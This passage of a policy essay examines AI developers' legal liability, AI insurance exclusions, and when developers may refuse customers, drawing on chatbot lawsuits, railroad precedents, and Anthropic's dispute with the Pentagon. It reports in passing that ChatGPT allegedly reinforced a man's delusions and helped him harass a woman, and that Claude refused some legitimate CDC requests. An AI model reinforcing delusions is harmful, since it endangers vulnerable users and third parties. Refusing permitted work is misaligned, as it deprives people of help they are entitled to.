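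The homebuilt planes also suggest that if liability made hosted models expensive or overcautious, some customers might switch to open models with fewer safeguards.

### Reasons not to look for dangers

A model's safety also depends on how hard its developer looks for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from looking. A developer that tests whether its model encourages delusions may find a problem it can fix. But the test also creates evidence that may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

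Companies in other industries have the same problem, but many of them have a regulator that can demand tests. Ramakrishnan is especially worried about AI because developers have most of the expertise and nobody yet understands the worst risks well.

There is some evidence that legal risk affects what companies say and do about safety. Jones and Hunziker (1994), in *Overview and Perspectives*, reported that car engineers felt constrained about discussing design changes because a plaintiff could present a change as proof that the old design was deficient. The FDA's records provide more systematic evidence. From 1999 to 2019, the agency kept some injury reports for about 100 types of medical device in a non-public database. Galasso and Luo compared these with the agency's public reports and found that the public availability of injury information significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits.

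Liability could even encourage a developer to release a model's weights, which is riskier than hosting the model. If an attacker uses a hosted model, the developer's logs may prove it, but if the attacker has downloaded the weights, the victims may never find out which model was used. But under negligence law, the developer also has to consider that a jury may find the open release careless. Strict liability lacks this deterrent, which is one reason Ramakrishnan does not think it would solve the problem.

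Developers still have reason to test, because failing to run an obvious test can itself be negligent and a record of thorough testing is a developer's best defence. But they have less reason to look for a subtle danger that nobody outside the company suspects.

Reporting duties can help because they stop developers from choosing to stay silent. SB 53's duty covers only critical incidents, so it would miss most individual injuries, such as an overdose. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it failed to disclose the harm or to take reasonable steps to discover it. This would make silence more expensive for developers, but only when a victim finds enough evidence without their help to win.

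Legislators could also limit how plaintiffs use what a company discloses. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals send their analysis of medical errors to patient safety organisations and generally keeps that analysis out of court. Patients can still use their own medical records as evidence. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's report on why its model gave wrong doses, while letting the subscriber obtain the log of her conversation. A company could abuse a broad rule, though, by putting all its damaging evidence into protected reports.

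SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. This protection helps when a company hides a danger it knows about, but not when the company has avoided finding out.

### Disasters that cost more than the developer has

A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages deters it less once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three sets of safety measures. The expected losses in the table follow from his figures.

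| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss under strict liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m | $205m |

The comprehensive measures are best for society because their total cost, including the remaining risk, is $400 million, compared with $2.01 billion for the basic measures. But a developer that cared only about its own money would choose the basic ones.

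Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer can escape liability. In this example, if courts required the advanced measures, the developer would adopt them for $50 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive measures, which are the safest, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would still choose the basic measures and risk bankruptcy.

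A richer developer, with more than $37.5 billion in assets, would choose the comprehensive measures even under strict liability, although it could pay for less than a fifth of the disaster. Some developers are now much larger than that. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. A company's market value is not cash, however, and its shares could lose most of their value after a disaster. Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion.

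Companies of this size could pay for the individual injuries now before the courts. They might not be able to pay for a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, since Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. The app firm in the wrong-dose example, though, might go bankrupt after a few overdoses.

Liability can also make a company in trouble more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes how a developer that has caused a huge loss and is awaiting the court's judgment may rush out a risky but profitable model, because the profits could save it and it has little left to lose. He calls this a "gamble for resurrection". The threat of another lawsuit might not change such a company's behaviour, but a rule that requires tests before release would still apply to it.

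### Insurers back away from AI

Insurance can restore some of the missing incentive. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Nuclear law relies partly on compulsory insurance, but many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risk.

In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered claims from any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to cover practically every foundation model.

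Insurers do not have to use these forms, as Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points out. By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, according to a lawyer whom Carrier Management (2026) interviewed. One form excludes bodily injury arising from generative AI. If the health-app firm's insurer added it to the firm's general liability policy, the policy would probably not cover the subscriber's overdose.

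Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A policy without an AI exclusion may cover an AI accident, but the insurer and its customer may have to argue about the wording after someone gets hurt.

Large developers have trouble getting enough cover too. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic had warned investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance market can cover. The company's insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

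If app firms cannot get insurance, injured people will have more reason to sue developers, much as Vitek's patients turned to DuPont. Many plastics suppliers that stayed in the implant market demanded indemnities and proof of insurance from their customers. A developer that made the same demand would exclude firms whose insurers refuse to cover AI.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policy to help build a market for AI insurance. The lack of such a market is also a problem for Weil's compulsory insurance proposal, which would block any model that nobody would insure, unless its developer could cover the risk itself. Blocking a model may be right if its chance of causing a catastrophe is unknown, but the requirement would favour the richest developers.

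### What chatbot companies changed after families sued

Companies can change their products long before a court decides whether they are liable. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over her son's suicide. As the suit became public, the company announced new protections for minors, a notice for users who had spent an hour on the app, and clearer reminders that its characters are not real people. In December, days after families in Texas also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. It introduced the controls in March 2025. On 29 October 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November.

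Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. On the same day OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls for ChatGPT, and it released them on 29 September. The controls let parents set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT and can alert parents to signs of serious distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be under 18.

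The timing makes it likely that the Raine suit at least hastened OpenAI's announcement. But the case also received a lot of publicity, and OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. In September 2025, before the controls came out, the FTC also ordered OpenAI, Character Technologies and five other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots.

Legislation probably mattered more than lawsuits to Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Judge Conway let most of her claims continue, but only 16 days after California enacted safety rules for companion chatbots and one day after US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators in explaining its decision. But California's law did not require a ban, so the pending lawsuits may have given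 the company a reason to go further.

Publicity can have similar effects without a family's lawsuit. In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, two months after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

These causes are hard to separate because each strengthened the others. The lawsuits made private conversations public, journalists reported them, and parents who had sued then testified to Congress. There is also no good comparison group like the one that foreign device makers provided in the implant study. The dates support the claim that lawsuits sped up some changes, but they do not show how much the companies would have done without the lawsuits.

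It is also unclear how much the changes have reduced harm. Parental controls do not protect adults like Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. Many of them concern conversations that predate the new protections, so their number does not prove that the protections failed.

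## Whether a developer can owe both a duty to serve and a duty to refuse

Suppose the developer in the wrong-dose example learns from its logs that the health app keeps giving doses above the printed maximum, and the app firm ignores the developer's warnings. If the developer keeps selling the firm access and another subscriber gets hurt, a jury could find the developer careless. If it cuts the firm off, the firm might be able to sue under a law requiring equal terms, especially if the developer sells a health app of its own.

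Most judges would probably side with the developer here, because it has evidence that the app is hurting people. The conflict is harder to resolve when the developer only suspects a danger, or when refusing a customer also helps its own business. American railroads have faced a harsher version for decades, since they must carry chemicals they would rather refuse and may have to pay if those chemicals escape.

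### Railroads that must carry chlorine

Cities use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the gas from a punctured tank car can kill people nearby. In 2008, railroads told their federal regulator that one such accident could put a company out of business (*Railroads Ask for Shared Liability Under Common Carrier Obligation*, BNA's Environmental Compliance Bulletin, 2008). They wanted permission to make the shippers of these chemicals cover the railroads' liability for any release. A shippers' group replied that the regulator had no power to allow this (*Rails Ask Shippers to Share Risk*, MHL News).

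In February 2009 Union Pacific tried to refuse to carry chlorine for US Magnesium, a Utah company that wanted to send it to Louisiana and Texas. The railroad declined to quote a price and asked its regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, how far its duty to carry chlorine went. According to the Board (2009), the trips would average 1,900 miles and pass through several large cities, two of them officially classed as high-threat areas. The Transportation Department and the Transportation Security Administration opposed Union Pacific, and only one other railroad, CSX, supported it, according to Watson, in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat*.

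The Surface Transportation Board ruled in June that Union Pacific had to quote rates and carry the chlorine. The order covered only "the movements at issue in this case" (Chemical Facility Security News, *STB Decision on UP Petition*, 2009). Union Pacific also could not avoid carrying chlorine by charging too much. In a separate case about two chlorine routes to Arizona, the Board found Union Pacific's rates unreasonably high and let US Magnesium recover up to $1 million over five years (Surface Transportation Board, 2010). A federal court upheld that decision.

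Nobody had settled who should pay for an accident. In August 2010 the Surface Transportation Board proposed a committee of shippers, railroads, insurers and tank-car owners to work it out, but dropped the idea the following April. Comments on the proposal had raised antitrust problems and "sharply conflicting positions on fundamental legal questions" (quoted in Vantuono, *STB abandons hazmat liability proposal*). Union Pacific then added terms to its tariff requiring shippers to cover all liabilities that the railroad's own negligence or fault had not caused. In 2013 the Board refused to declare these terms reasonable, calling them overly broad and poorly supported.

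The argument was still going ten years later, when the American Chemistry Council complained in a letter to the Board, *Railroad Liability and Insurance Requirements for Shipments of Hazardous Materials* (2023), that railroads were using their market power to shift liability for risks they could best reduce. Railroads can best reduce the risks that depend on track and train maintenance. But a shipper decides how much chlorine to send and how far, and if it never pays for accidents, it has little reason to sell to customers closer to home.

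The railroads' experience shows that a business can operate under both a duty to serve and heavy liability. It shows less about how a developer should treat a suspicious customer. Chlorine is about equally dangerous whoever ships it, so the government can write safety rules for the tank cars and the route. The Board could also hear from two departments that knew the risks. A model's danger depends much more on who is using it and for what. A closer precedent is the steamboat case of 1835, in which Justice Story allowed the owners to turn away passengers of suspicious character.

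### How developers choose their customers

Developers currently have no general duty to serve, and they select customers mainly through usage policies, account bans and restricted releases. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values, runs systems that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a policy that forbids certain uses. The policy for defence work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

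These controls can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A small laboratory with the same problem might not have got anyone's attention.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to an entire model, Mythos, which had strong hacking skills. Under Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Such a head start makes sense because the same skills help attackers and defenders, and repairs take time. But Anthropic also decided which companies could protect their products first. If it had left out a security firm that competed with one of its partners, an equal-terms law would have required it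 to explain how the two firms differed.

### The stalker's account

A ban works only if the developer acts on what it knows. In April 2026 a San Francisco woman, suing as Jane Doe, brought a case against OpenAI over a former boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot encouraged his belief that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. It also alleges that ChatGPT wrote dozens of reports in the style of a psychologist, including one that rated his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%, and that he sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

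According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day an employee reviewed the account, which contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", and decided the ban was a mistake. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. When Doe sued, he was about to leave a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state.

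Her first claim is negligent entrustment, which people normally bring against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. It amounts to a duty to refuse a customer the supplier should have known was dangerous.

On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer ban. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he also made OpenAI give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That seems to conflict with Doe's November report, unless by "the situation" the company meant the man's coming release.

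The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless. It also required little of the company, because the account was already suspended. But a court order is one way to resolve the conflict between the two duties, and Ramzanali and Rajan's draft neutrality law would let a developer obey such an order. Few victims could get one in time, though. Doe knew who was threatening her and that he was using ChatGPT, but a stranger on somebody's list of targets would not know either of these things.

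### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about whether a supplier may limit what a powerful customer does with a model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

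The Pentagon held that the armed forces, not a vendor, decide how to fight within the law. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat would have imposed the strongest form of a duty to serve, because the customer would also have set the terms. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

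After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also rejected the designation under the first law. The usage restrictions were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

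On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might fail during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the legal reasoning. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the judges held that this does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped how each new version behaved, and the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

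Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed with words such as "sabotage", meant something deceptive, and that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems better because every developer shapes the next version of its model, so on the majority's view almost any supplier could become a security risk by insisting on a limit the Pentagon dislikes.

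On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the second law and Lin's ruling against the other measures both stand.

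Neither court held that Anthropic had to sell Claude without its restrictions, and both sides in the San Francisco case accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. The courts disagreed about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses. If the Washington ruling survives, it will also discourage developers from keeping the ability to retrain their models, because the majority treated that ability as part of the risk. Yet retraining lets a developer correct dangerous behaviour, which negligence law encourages.

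An equal-terms law would not have helped the Pentagon much. Anthropic had offered it looser terms than ordinary customers got, so the department was objecting to the limits themselves, not to discrimination.

### When a refusal is reasonable

A developer can owe both duties if each depends on what was reasonable given what it knew. Suppose a new customer wants to use a model to test the security of computer networks. There is a 99% chance that the customer is an honest firm that would gain $100,000 from access, and a 1% chance that it is a criminal group that would do $5 million of damage. The expected benefit of serving it is $99,000 and the expected harm is $50,000, so the developer should accept the customer.

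If the developer were strictly liable for its customers' crimes, accepting would cost it $50,000 on average. If an honest firm could claim $20,000 for a wrongful refusal, refusing would cost $19,800 on average. Leaving aside its fee, the developer would therefore refuse a customer it ought to serve. Under negligence, it would accept, because it would owe nothing for a reasonable decision to do so, even if the customer turned out to be a criminal.

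If a credible warning raises the chance of a criminal group to 10%, the expected harm rises to $500,000 and the benefit falls to $90,000. Accepting would then be careless. Because refusing would be reasonable, a neutrality law with a sensible exception would not penalise it, and the developer could refuse without breaking either duty.

Real judges would not have these percentages. A developer unsure how a court will see a case will usually prefer to refuse, because damages for a death are much larger than damages for a lost subscription. Legislators could protect honest decisions in doubtful cases, but the broader the protection, the easier it is for developers to pass off a commercial refusal as a safety measure.

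The draft neutrality law would need a better misuse exception. Ramzanali and Rajan give examples of legitimate refusals, such as denying access to terrorists or slowing down a known spammer. But the exception would not clearly cover the health-app firm, which is only careless, so the developer would have to argue under the general rule that cutting the firm off was not "unjust or unreasonable". A safer draft would state that a developer may refuse a customer whose product is likely to injure people.

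### Published rules and appeals

The draft would require developers to publish their policies on denying service, but it would not let refused customers appeal. Publishing the policies makes unequal treatment easier to spot, though criminals could also use very detailed rules to learn what to avoid. A developer could publish the broad grounds for refusal and keep its detection methods secret.

A developer could announce that it will not serve companies owned by its competitors and apply that rule consistently, but this would not make the rule fair. Reid found the same loophole in the old carrier test. The law would have to define which grounds for refusal are acceptable, as well as require developers to disclose them.

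An appeal would have helped the disease control agency if Anthropic had been slower to respond. Appeals can also go wrong. Doe alleges that an OpenAI employee restored the man's account within days, and that nobody he had threatened had any say. In a case involving threats to particular people, the account should stay blocked during the appeal, and the reviewer should look for reports from possible victims. A business that loses access for commercial reasons should keep its access during the appeal. Otherwise, an appeal that took a month would have been of little use to Windsurf.

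### Checking who the customer is

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and developers could do something similar. Identity checks would make bans more effective, because a banned user can otherwise return with a new email address. They would also let a developer give a hacking model to a hospital's security team while refusing someone who merely claims to work there.

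Identity checks would not have stopped the alleged stalker, because his real name would have revealed nothing alarming when he signed up. Many people become dangerous only after they open an account, so checks cannot replace monitoring how people use a model. Checking the app firm would also tell the developer nothing about the app's subscribers. Requiring every developer to identify every user of every app would be expensive, and it would be intrusive for people who want help with a letter. It makes more sense to require checks only for the most dangerous capabilities.

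Some banks that fear liability for their customers have closed the accounts of whole groups, such as money-transfer firms, because checking each customer costs more than the accounts earn. In January 2021 a US bank regulator adopted a rule that would have made the largest banks assess customers individually, against measurable standards set in advance, but it shelved the rule two weeks later. A similar standard for AI developers would let them refuse a security firm that failed a check, but not refuse all security firms as a group.

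### Who should judge a refusal

A developer could use a safety exception to disguise an anti-competitive refusal. Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting off Windsurf were commercial, but under a neutrality law with a safety exception, a company in its position would have a strong incentive to find a safety reason. Safety and commercial reasons can also be hard to separate, as with Anthropic's limits on using Claude Fable 5 to build competing models. Helping others build powerful models may be dangerous, and preventing it also protects Anthropic's business.

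A developer's safety reason for refusing a customer is more believable if the developer wrote it down before refusing, applies the same limit to customers who do not compete with it, and has no milder option, such as closer monitoring. It is less believable if the developer's own app offers the service it calls too dangerous for others to sell. When the refused customer is a competitor, the law could reasonably require the developer to prove its safety reason, since the developer has the evidence. In other cases, the customer should have to show that the refusal was unreasonable, because developers could otherwise face too many lawsuits from customers they banned for abuses such as spamming.

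Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce their rule, mentioning the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, and possibly state attorneys general and private suits. A competition agency would know how to recognise a pretext but might not know whether a model could help someone attack a power station. The rail regulator had the same problem with chlorine, and could draw on the views of departments that dealt with transport safety. An AI regulator would need similar advice from model testers who work for neither the developer nor its customer.

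When the government is the customer, it should not make the final decision on whether a developer's refusal is legitimate. If an agency under the President's control had held that power, it could have overruled Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon without invoking the Defense Production Act. Appeals to an independent court would reduce that risk, but the Washington ruling suggests that judges may defer heavily to the government on national security. A neutrality law could address this by stating that it gives no customer, including the government, a right to uses that the developer forbids to everyone.
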